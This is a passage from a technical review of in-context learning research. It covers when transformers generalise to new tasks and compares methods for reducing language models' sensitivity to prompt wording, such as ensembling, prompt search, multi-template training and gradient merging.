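These numbers depend on the set-up. A smaller transformer's threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Increasing the number of coefficients from 8 to 32 raised the threshold from roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tasks, a modest rise given how fast the space of possible tasks grows with each coefficient. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made the model less accurate.

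### Whether the general method lasts

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive a similar competition from the data alone. Their training set has N documents of T words. Each document draws its words at random from one of D topics, and a topic is a list of probabilities for the K words in the vocabulary. A specialised predictor stores the D topics and works out which one the document belongs to. The general method counts words in the document so far and predicts word a with probability

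(count of a + 1) / (t + K)

after t words, which works equally well for a topic that never occurred in training.

Storing the topics means estimating D(K − 1) numbers, and even an ideal learner pays an average excess loss of about D(K − 1)/(2NT) for doing so from limited data. Specialisation therefore takes hold once the number of training words, NT, passes DK. The general method becomes available at about

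N = K² / (2TG)

documents, where G is how much the method improves on guessing uniformly. D does not appear in this formula, so with enough topics the general method comes first. With 32 words, 512 topics and 128 words per document, specialisation sets in at around 128 documents, and doubling the topics doubles that figure.

One-layer transformers followed both formulas closely. When the training set grew past the second point, their predictions on new topics got worse again. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a model will inevitably stop using the general method as training data increase, unless something limits the model or its training.

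That is hard to reconcile with the models that Raventós and colleagues trained on more tasks than the threshold, which became more general with more data. A shortage of data cannot explain this, because their 32,768 tasks amount to about 262,000 coefficients and a standard training run supplied 128 million prompts. More likely, the transformer or its training made so many tasks hard to store. Training a small model four times as long did not change its threshold, but models that are larger or trained for much longer might still specialise.

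### Training on part of the task space

The new tasks so far came from the same distribution as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) instead removed a region of tasks from training. Each task was again a list of coefficients. Here there were ten, scaled so that their squares sum to 1, which makes each task a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks came from a cap of this sphere, the points within an angle φ of a fixed pole. The cap is half the sphere when φ is 90° and the whole sphere when φ is 180°.

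Twelve transformers with the GPT-2 architecture were trained on caps with φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and each was tested on tasks from narrow bands at every distance from the pole. Prompts contained 50 examples. Models trained with φ below about 120° did well only on tasks inside their training cap, while those trained with larger φ did about equally well everywhere, including on the far side of the sphere. With label noise of variance 0.25, this threshold rose to about 135°.

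A 120° cap covers about 94% of the tasks, because most of the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere lies near its equator. A 135° cap covers about 99%. Success on the remaining tasks still takes more than filling in small gaps, since the far pole is 60° from the nearest training task. Goddard and colleagues found the change at about the same angle in three dimensions, where a 120° cap covers only 75% of the sphere. The angle also stayed about the same with 2, 3 or 10 layers. It seems to matter more than the share of tasks covered, and nobody has explained why it is about 120°.

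With few demonstrations, specialised models trained on narrow caps were more accurate than least squares on tasks inside the cap, because training had already narrowed the range of likely answers. Similar changes occurred at about 135° in a classification task, and at about 60° or 135° in small nonlinear networks, depending on how the researchers sampled the parameters.

Goddard and colleagues varied both the width of the cap and the number of tasks. They trained 480 models, four for each combination of 12 half-angles and ten task counts between 4 and 2,048, and counted a normalised error below 0.01 as success.

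| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks on the far side |
|---|---|---|
| Few | failure | failure |
| Many, from a narrow cap | success | failure |
| Many, from a wide cap | success | success |

The boundary for success on the far side ran diagonally across the diagram, so the number of tasks a model needed depended on the width of its cap. Some models succeeded with 2,048 tasks or fewer, well below the main threshold of Raventós and colleagues. The two results are not directly comparable, because success here means an error below a cut-off, whereas Raventós and colleagues based their threshold on whether more data would push the model towards recall.

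### Why fitting the training tasks too well would hurt

A Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the cap gives zero probability to every task outside it. If the demonstrations come from a task outside the cap, the predictor can at best converge on the closest task inside. For a 120° cap and a test task 175° from the pole, the closest task is 55° away, which gives a squared error of about 0.85, where always predicting zero would give an error of 1. The transformer trained on that cap, however, had an error close to zero. Models trained on caps of 45° or more already showed some ability on tasks outside their cap.

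The Bayesian theorems of Xie and colleagues and of Ma and colleagues describe a model that predicts its training data as well as possible, and they give no guarantee for tasks that never occurred in pretraining. The transformers here generalised to such tasks because they predicted their training data less well than that model would.

The models may still be Bayesian in a looser sense. Ridge regression is a Bayesian method whose prior covers all coefficients, and Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior would reproduce their models' behaviour. So the evidence counts only against Bayesian inference over the pretraining tasks.

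Another possible explanation is that a linear method carries over to combinations of its training tasks. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, proved this for a single layer of linear attention. If some training tasks use only the first input and others only the second, the trained layer can also solve tasks that use both, although none occurred in training. Outside the span of the training tasks (everything one can make by adding and scaling them), the error with very long prompts is

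q sin²θ + σ²,

where q is the dimension of the span and θ is the angle between the test tasks and the span. At 30° the layer misses a quarter of the signal, and at 90° it misses all of it. A GPT-2 model showed the same pattern. So did an experiment by Hill, Eyre and Creager in 2025, which Goddard and colleagues cite, where transformers failed on tasks at right angles to those in training.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that, in general, models succeed on out-of-distribution tasks because those tasks lie within the span of the training tasks. This cannot explain the threshold at 120°. Even a 15° cap contains tasks in ten independent directions, so it spans the whole space, but models trained on narrow caps failed outside them.

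Variety can also prevent a model from learning a shortcut. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses a task in which a rule based on position fits every training sequence but fails on some test sequences. The paper proves that the trained transformer avoids this rule if its training data are diverse enough.

### Matching training tasks to test tasks

More variety is not always better, because it also matters whether the training tasks vary in the same directions as the test tasks. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived an exact formula for this in linear attention. Let C_train and C_test be the covariance matrices of the training and test tasks, which record how much the coefficients vary in each direction. The error is the sum of two parts. One does not depend on the directions of the test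 tasks, and the other is the misalignment,

(1/d) tr(C_test K),

where d is the number of inputs and K is a matrix calculated from C_train, the noise, the length of the prompts and the amount of training data. K is large in the directions where the training tasks vary little.

A rough version replaces K with the inverse of C_train, which gives the average ratio of test variance to training variance. Suppose the training tasks vary in two directions, with variances 4 and 1.

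| Test tasks | Test variances | Rough misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 4 and 1 | (4/4 + 1/1)/2 = 1.00 |
| Reversed mix | 1 and 4 | (1/4 + 4/1)/2 = 2.13 |
| All in the stronger direction | 5 and 0 | (5/4 + 0/1)/2 = 0.63 |

The easiest test tasks here are those concentrated in the strongest direction of the training mix, rather than those that follow the mix itself. Letey and colleagues proved the same for the full measure, provided the number of training prompts exceeds d². They also found that adding training tasks can increase the error if the test tasks lie in directions that are weak in training, presumably because the model learns more precisely to discount those directions. With few training tasks, training on a mix concentrated on fewer directions gave a lower error than training on the test mix itself, since the model could at least learn those directions well.

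The derivation assumes that inputs, tasks and noise are normally distributed, that inputs have the same distribution in training and testing, and that the prompts and the number of tasks grow in proportion to d in the limit. In a two-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention and 20 inputs, the measure ranked test distributions by difficulty almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The rough version, a simple ratio, reached 0.96 in the same test.

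### The trade-off from heavy tails

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are fairly common in it. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, proved that pretraining on such a mix of tasks makes unusual tasks easier to identify but requires more training tasks. For identification, they consider an ideal Bayesian predictor with T examples from a true task θ*. The expected distance between the tasks it considers likely and the true one is at most

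(C/T) log(1/π(θ*)) + a remainder of order (log T)/T,

where π(θ*) is the probability density of the true task in pretraining and C is a constant that depends on how one measures the distance. The rarer the task, the more examples the predictor needs.

The next table gives log(1/π(θ*)) for tasks that consist of a single number. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, and the heavy-tailed one is a Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.

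| Distance of the true task from the mean | Normal distribution | Heavy-tailed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 18.9 | 7.7 |

For a task at distance 6, the main term is 60% smaller with heavy tails. At distance 1 it is slightly larger.

The drawback of heavier tails appears in a second bound, on the gap between a trained model's error on its training data and its error on new tasks. This bound shrinks as 1/√N with the number of training tasks N. But when the allowed probability of failure δ is very small, the bound also contains the factor δ^(−1/q), where q is the highest power of the task's size that has a finite average. Heavier tails make q smaller and the factor larger. With δ = 0.001, the factor is about 32 for the distribution in the table (q = 2) and about 2.2 for a t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom (q = 9). The bound also grows if the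 examples within a prompt depend strongly on one another. Among other conditions, it assumes that the noise within each task has light tails, even if the tasks themselves have heavy ones.

Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on regression, and the models behaved as the two bounds suggest. With unlimited training tasks, a normal distribution of tasks gave the lowest error on test tasks near the centre, and heavy-tailed distributions did better on distant tasks. With few training tasks, the heavy tails lost their advantage. The identification bound should still not be read as a limit on real models, because it is infinite for tasks with zero density in pretraining, and the models of Goddard and colleagues solved such tasks.

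### Are the new tasks really new?

In all these regression studies, a new task is a new set of coefficients for a familiar type of rule. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, tested new types of rule. They trained one GPT-2 model on linear rules, one on quadratic rules and one on small neural networks, then tested each on the other two types. With enough examples, each model's error approached that of the best rule of the type it was trained on. The model trained on linear rules, for instance, in effect fitted the best straight line to data from a curve. A model trained on all three types used whichever type fitted the prompt best, even when none was right.

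This result is consistent with that of Goddard and colleagues, because their far-side tasks were still linear. The two results could both come from a model that has learned a general method for one class of rules and applies it to every task.

Wang and colleagues extend the argument to meaningless labels. In tests by Wei and colleagues, large models could classify texts labelled "foo" and "bar". A model could do this without learning a new task, by recognising the sentiment as usual, finding a demonstration with the same sentiment and copying its label. To test this idea, Wang and colleagues trained small transformers to apply a linear rule and then retrieve the matching label. Training on a wide enough range of labels let a model handle labels it had never seen, but did not help when the underlying rule was quadratic, even if the right label was in the prompt. Success with "foo" and "bar"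 is therefore good evidence that a model can attach new names to a distinction it knows, but weak evidence that it can learn a new distinction.

Wang and colleagues also gave Llama-3-8B a task that almost certainly never occurred in its training. A random linear rule, applied to the model's own word vectors, sorted words into ten classes. Accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing, but much higher when the model only had to find an earlier copy of the same word and repeat its label. The test is very hard because the word vectors have 4,096 components, so the rule has about 41,000 random coefficients, and it ignores what the words mean. A GPT-2 model learned such a task, but only after training on it. Llama's failure does not show that it could not learn a new rule about meaning or grammar, and Wang and colleagues accept that models can handle new instances of familiar kinds of task.

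*Illusion or Algorithm?* takes a position between the two sides. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) built tasks from random tokens, which cannot have appeared in the training data in that order. In the simplest task, the prompt contains a random sequence, other random tokens, and then the start of the same sequence again, and the model has to predict the next token in the sequence. Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters did this with 93–100% accuracy, so memorised sequences cannot explain their success.

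Models were less accurate on harder patterns. When asked to return the word at a fixed position in a list of four, Llama-3.1-8B was right 99% of the time for the last word but only 34% for the third. Models also copied rarer tokens less accurately. In the largest Pythia model, accuracy had a correlation of −0.76 with a token's place in the vocabulary, which is a rough guide to rarity. A program that copies symbols would work for any symbol, so Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm. However, as in the grammar tests with rare symbols, the lower accuracy may only mean that the model represents rare tokens poorly.

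Ordinary text also teaches models to copy, since names and phrases recur in almost every document. Copying random tokens is therefore a familiar task with new content, which is compatible with what Wang and colleagues claim.

Researchers chose every training task in the regression experiments, so they know exactly which test tasks are new. But Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide a web corpus into tasks and count them, so a threshold of 16,000 tasks or an angle of 120° has no known equivalent for a language model. None of these studies removes a whole kind of task from a text corpus, the way Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed renditions from image data.

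## Methods for reducing prompt sensitivity

Some methods, including the calibration methods described earlier, reduce prompt sensitivity while the model is in use. They don't change its weights, so users have to repeat the work for each task or even each question. Other methods change the weights during training, which takes more work at the start but no extra work per answer.

### Combining the answers to several prompts

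A user can put the same question to a model under several templates and combine the results. The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) lists averaging the label probabilities, averaging them with more weight on better prompts, and taking a majority vote. *Mind Your Format* (2024) recommends plain averaging because voting did poorly on tasks with many classes. Voting and averaging can give different answers. If three templates give "positive" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, the majority vote is positive, but the average is 0.40, so the averaged answer is negative. With N templates, the model runs N times per question.

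Combining helps only if the prompts lead to different errors. Five prompts that are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 84% of the time if their errors are independent, and 70% of the time if they all fail on the same questions. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives a formula for the cases in between:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts and N_eff is the number of independent votes that would be equally informative. With ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6, and no number of votes is worth more than 1/0.3 = 3.3. *Ask Me Anything* (2022) found that predictions from different prompts were highly correlated. It therefore replaced the majority vote with weak supervision, a technique for combining unreliable sources without labelled data.

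Voting across prompts can fail to improve on the best single prompt. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared a starting prompt with seven alternatives on 120 claims, asking a model to judge whether each claim was grounded in evidence. The model was wrong on 49 claims under every prompt. One alternative got right every claim that any of the others did, so no vote among them could be more accurate.

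Nitarach tried to make errors less correlated by prompting the attempts that vote on an answer to use different strategies, such as working backwards or starting with small cases. The test used gpt-oss-120b, with eight attempts at each of 50 olympiad-level problems. With one prompt for all eight attempts, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. With three different mixtures of prompts, it solved 40, 40 and 38, so mixing had no clear effect.

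Nitarach argues that mixing prompts didn't help much because random sampling had already made the errors uncorrelated, since every measured correlation was negative. But the correlations are negative because of how the paper estimates ρ. It calculates both the accuracy and the correlation from the same N attempts at a single problem, so the formula gives −1/(N − 1) whatever the answers are. The reported values of −0.500 for three attempts and −0.143 for eight match this formula. The experiment still shows that mixing prompts didn't help much, but it doesn't show why.

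Adding prompts can also make the combined answer worse. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) used votes from 22 CLIP prompt templates to classify images, and the most accurate groups of templates generally contained fewer than 22.

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared several methods in *When Punctuation Matters*, using 52 tasks and eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Averaging over templates significantly reduced the spread in accuracy across prompt formats in four of the eight models, but it lowered accuracy, sometimes because one bad template pulled the average down. Batch calibration reduced the spread in six models and raised accuracy in all eight with almost no extra computation, though it degraded most when 90% of the examples belonged to one class.

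### Automated prompt search

A developer can also search for one good prompt instead of combining several. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The model answers a set of training examples with a starting prompt. A second model receives the prompt and the examples the first model got wrong, and proposes revisions. The program scores the revisions on a separate validation set, keeps the best and repeats the cycle, up to three times in this study. The final score comes from a test set not used in the search.

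The separate test set is necessary because choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours prompts that scored well by chance. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 70% and the validation set has 25 examples. If their scores vary independently, the highest will be about 83% on average. The effect is smaller in practice because similar prompts have correlated scores.

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) measured how much of the accuracy gained on validation examples by revising prompts is lost on test examples. GPT-5 revised prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, using validation sets of 14 to 32 examples. In the 17 runs that ended with a revised prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 on test examples.

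| Task and model | Validation gain (points) | Test gain (points) | Test answers corrected | Test answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay law, GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |
| Hearsay law, GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 7 | 6 |
| Competition mathematics, GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 |
| Following instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 12 | 2 |
| Removing private details, GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 |

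The search worked well for instructions and privacy, where a prompt can define a good answer. On hearsay law, the validation gains almost disappeared, and the new prompts mostly replaced old errors with new ones. When Mitra and Mahmud gave the optimiser the test examples in a diagnostic run, accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% without them.

Small development sets also made prompt selection unreliable in other studies. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, two prompts tied on 24 development examples but differed by 8 points on 120 held-out ones. In *MAGE* (2026), a search with 30 training examples produced prompts that scored 34.0%, compared with 62.4% for the starting prompt. A search with a small validation set can still improve a prompt, however. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used only 24 validation tasks, and the chosen prompt raised the average reward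 from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 test tasks with new topics. The validation gain was larger, which the paper attributes to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge.

A successful search finds a better prompt but doesn't make the model less sensitive to prompt changes. *Beyond Magic Words* points out that optimizing prompts for accuracy alone can produce ones that fail when paraphrased, and *TextReg* (2026) warns of similar failures when the task shifts.

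### Estimating scores over many prompts

Developers need to measure prompt sensitivity before trying to reduce it, and measuring it takes a lot of compute. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so testing 100 prompt templates on all of them takes about 1.4 million runs. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents PromptEval, a method that estimates the results from a small sample of those runs.

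It borrows a model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the ability of the student and the difficulty of the question. Here the prompt template takes the place of the student:

P(template i gets question j right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j))),

where θ_i is the quality of the template and β_j the difficulty of the question. A template with θ = 1 has a 73% chance on a question with β = 0 and a 27% chance on one with β = 2.

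PromptEval runs a sample of template-question pairs in which each template and each question appears about equally often. It fits a θ for each template and a β for each question to the results, then uses them to predict the probability of a correct answer for each pair it did not run. A template's estimated accuracy is the average of its observed results and predicted probabilities over all questions. The method can also predict θ from features of the template, such as its punctuation or a vector that represents its text, so that results for one template inform the estimates for similar ones.

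Maia Polo and colleagues accurately estimated the distribution of accuracies across 100 templates on MMLU, using no more evaluations than it takes to run two templates in full. Estimating the median took the fewest evaluations, and estimating the extremes, including worst-case accuracy, took more.

In a test of 15 open models on 100 prompt templates, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the highest overall MMLU score under every template, but the typical spread across templates within a single subject was around 10 points. Averaging over MMLU's 57 subjects can therefore hide sensitivity that matters to someone who uses a model for only one of them.

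### Training on several templates

The training methods try to make the model itself less dependent on wording. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared them on four models without prior instruction tuning (Llama3.2-1B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B). They trained each model on 48 datasets and tested it on 11 others covering types of task absent from training. Every dataset had several human-written templates.

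Each weight update during training depends on which examples are in the batch. Sadrieh and Štefánik tried four ways of filling the batches. The table also includes two methods with added losses, explained below. Scores are in Rouge-L, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Contents of a batch | Llama3.2-1B: average | Llama3.2-1B: worst template | Llama3.2-1B: best template | Llama3.1-8B: worst template |
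|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One fixed template per dataset | 0.479 | 0.210 | 0.629 | 0.519 |
| All shuffled | Random mix of examples and templates | 0.531 | 0.310 | 0.623 | 0.458 |
| All in one batch | Each example under all its templates | 0.524 | 0.379 | 0.608 | 0.464 |
| One at a time | Many examples under one template | 0.534 | 0.363 | 0.634 | 0.493 |
| PPCL | Several templates, with consistency loss | 0.531 | 0.316 | 0.639 | 0.470 |
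| CoIN | Several templates, with contrastive loss | 0.511 | 0.302 | 0.613 | 0.530 |

Training with one template at a time raised Llama3.2-1B's worst-template score from 0.210 to 0.363. Five passes over the single-template data raised the score only to 0.242, so more training steps do not explain the gain. Qwen3-0.6B improved by a similar amount, from 0.308 to 0.449. On Llama3.1-8B, however, every method except CoIN lowered the worst-template score.

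Sadrieh and Štefánik recommend training with one template at a time per batch or with fully shuffled batches. They argue that putting all templates in one batch narrows the gap between the best and worst templates mainly by lowering the best score. But on both small models, that design had slightly higher worst-template scores than one template at a time. In a related master's thesis, Sadrieh found that shuffling gave the highest average score of the batch designs on three of the four models. The significance tests in both works resample test examples but do not repeat the training, so small differences between batch designs may be due to chance.

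A gap between the best and worst templates remained under every method, at 57% of performance after training on a single template and about 40–47% for the multi-template methods. Few-shot prompting did not close the gap either. With four demonstrations and no training, Qwen3-8B had a slightly higher average score than after single-template training, but its worst-template score was 0.469, below the 0.485 after shuffled training.

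Training on varied formats can leave sensitivity almost unchanged. Seleznyov and colleagues trained eight models on data with many prompt formats using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the full network. Accuracy rose considerably, but the spread in accuracy across formats fell significantly in only one model.

### Adding a consistency or contrastive loss

Ordinary training rewards the right answer under each template separately. PPCL, short for prompt perturbation consistency learning, also penalises the model for giving different probabilities under different templates. For two templates, its loss is

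L = L₁ + L₂ + λ JS(p₁, p₂),

where L₁ and L₂ are the ordinary losses and λ sets the weight of the penalty. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average of KL(p₁ ‖ m) and KL(p₂ ‖ m), where m is the midpoint of the two distributions. If one template gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.5, JS is 0.10. It is zero if they agree, even on a wrong answer, so the ordinary losses are still necessary.

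CoIN, or contrastive instruction tuning, works on the hidden states. Its added loss is

−log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) ],

where s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the hidden states of one example under two templates, each s⁻ is its similarity to a different example, and τ is a temperature. The loss falls as versions of the same example move together and different examples move apart, including those with the same wording around them.

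Neither PPCL nor CoIN reliably improved on well-built batches. CoIN had the highest average on Qwen3-8B, at 0.673, but shuffled batches reached 0.668 without the extra loss. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the weight of the PPCL penalty on the two small models and took CoIN's settings from earlier work, so better tuning might help somewhat.

They then checked whether each loss had achieved its immediate aim. PPCL did so for the Llama models on familiar tasks. With PPCL, Llama3.2-1B's average divergence between templates was 0.024 on new examples of the training tasks, the lowest of any method, but 0.088 on new kinds of task, the highest in the comparison. The consistency it gained on the training tasks and templates did not carry over to the new tasks.

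CoIN failed for a different reason. It compares hidden states after the correct answer has been added to the text, and there it separated examples by meaning far better than any other method. But most of that advantage was gone at the end of the prompt, where a model in use has to start its answer without being given the correct one.

Sadrieh applied the loss at the end of the prompt. This greatly improved the separation there in both models, but sensitivity did not decrease, and average performance fell by 0.4 points on Llama3.2-1B and 4.4 on Qwen3-0.6B. The result counts against Liu and Chu's idea that models are sensitive because they fail to cluster equivalent prompts, since training produced much better clustering without making the models more robust. However, Sadrieh tested only the last layer of two small models.

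### Conflicting updates and the role of single questions

Sadrieh and Štefánik explain the weakness of putting all templates in one batch by comparing the gradients that different templates produce for the same examples. A gradient shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss. The average cosine similarity between the gradients was about 0.54, so they pointed in broadly similar directions. But for 57–64% of the weights, at least two templates produced gradients with opposite signs. The conflict was strongest in the early layers, which are closest to the input wording.

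That percentage is less alarming than it sounds, because a weight counts as conflicting even if only one template's direction differs from the rest. If the directions for five templates were random, 94% of the weights would be in conflict. A better test, which Sadrieh ran in the thesis, is to remove the conflict and see whether the model becomes more robust.

The thesis first asks whether sensitivity comes from templates that are bad for every question. Let the local span be the gap between the best and worst template for a single question, averaged over questions, and the global span the gap between the best and worst template for the whole dataset. The share due to the interaction of template and question is

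1 − global span / local span.

Suppose template 1 gets only question 1 right and template 2 gets only question 2 right. The local span is 1 and the global span is 0, so the interaction accounts for all of the local span. If template 1 instead gets both questions right and template 2 gets both wrong, the two spans are equal and the interaction's share is zero.

The 54% in the first section is the average of this share. The share exceeded 70% on WiC, a test of word meanings, but was 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task on which a few templates consistently did badly. The measure depends on the best and worst results for each question, so it can rise with the number of templates. Still, a large interaction limits what prompt search can achieve, since no single template is best for every question. PromptEval's formula has no term for the interaction, so although it can estimate a template's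 average accuracy, it is poorly suited to predicting which answers will change.

Sadrieh's method merges the gradients from different prompt templates by sign. Suppose three templates produce changes of +3, +2 and −4 to one weight. Their ordinary average is +0.33. The method discards the −4 because the sum is positive, then averages the other two to get +2.5. One version, Prompt-TIES, first sets the smallest 20% of each template's values to zero, while another, Prompt-DARE, drops 20% at random. WiSE-FT, by contrast, averages the weights of trained models.

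Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE both nearly halved the variance of each question's score across templates in the two small models, where training changed all the weights. In Llama3.2-1B, the variance fell from 0.119 with all templates in one batch to 0.067 with Prompt-TIES and 0.063 with Prompt-DARE. In Qwen3-0.6B, it fell from 0.111 to 0.056 with either method. Scores on the worst template changed much less. The advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA, possibly because LoRA's added weights do not line up in a way that allows merging one weight at a time.

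The variance covers only questions that the model gets right under at least one template. If training turns an unstable answer into one that is always wrong, the question drops out of the calculation and the model can look more robust. Sadrieh examined six questions by hand and found one such case. Prompt-TIES made the answers to four of the six fully consistent, but one of those four answers was always wrong.

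### How much of the remaining gap comes from scoring

Rouge-L scores an answer by how closely its wording matches the reference, so a correct answer can score low. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital is Canberra", the usual formula gives 0.4 because three of the answer's four words are not in the reference. Part of the 40–57% gap may therefore reflect how the answers were phrased rather than whether they were correct.

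Sadrieh and Štefánik also scored the models by rank classification, their name for log-likelihood scoring. On this measure, training with one template at a time raised Llama3.2-1B's worst-template score only from 0.403 to 0.418, a gain of 1.5 points compared with 15.3 in Rouge-L. The best-to-worst gap was smaller than in Rouge-L, but multi-template training did not narrow it. Averaged over the four models, the gap was about 26% of performance after single-template training and 26–29% with the other methods.

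Much of the Rouge-L gain may thus come from learning the expected answer format. This is plausible because the untrained Llama models mostly failed to follow the prompt format. It would also explain why gradient merging looks weaker under rank classification. Prompt-TIES reduced the variance on single questions by only 11% in Llama3.2-1B and 2% in Qwen3-0.6B compared with putting all templates in one batch.

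Rank classification can also hide changes in what the model would have written, so Sadrieh and Štefánik prefer Rouge-L. Average accuracy was 47–59% on tasks where guessing would give roughly 40%, which leaves little room for training methods to differ. In the answers that Sadrieh read, the trained models kept to the expected format but still changed their choice between templates, so format is not the whole explanation.

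Seleznyov and colleagues compared exact-match scoring of written answers with log-likelihood scoring on their own tasks. Gemma 2 9B had a standard deviation across formats of about 16 points with exact matching and 1.5 points with log-likelihood scoring. Hua and colleagues had found log-likelihood scoring to be the unstable method for Gemma 2. The prompts may explain the difference, since Seleznyov and colleagues included two demonstrations, which show the model what form the answer should take. Neither they nor Sadrieh and Štefánik used an LLM judge, so it remains unclear how much these training methods reduce changes in the meaning of the answers.
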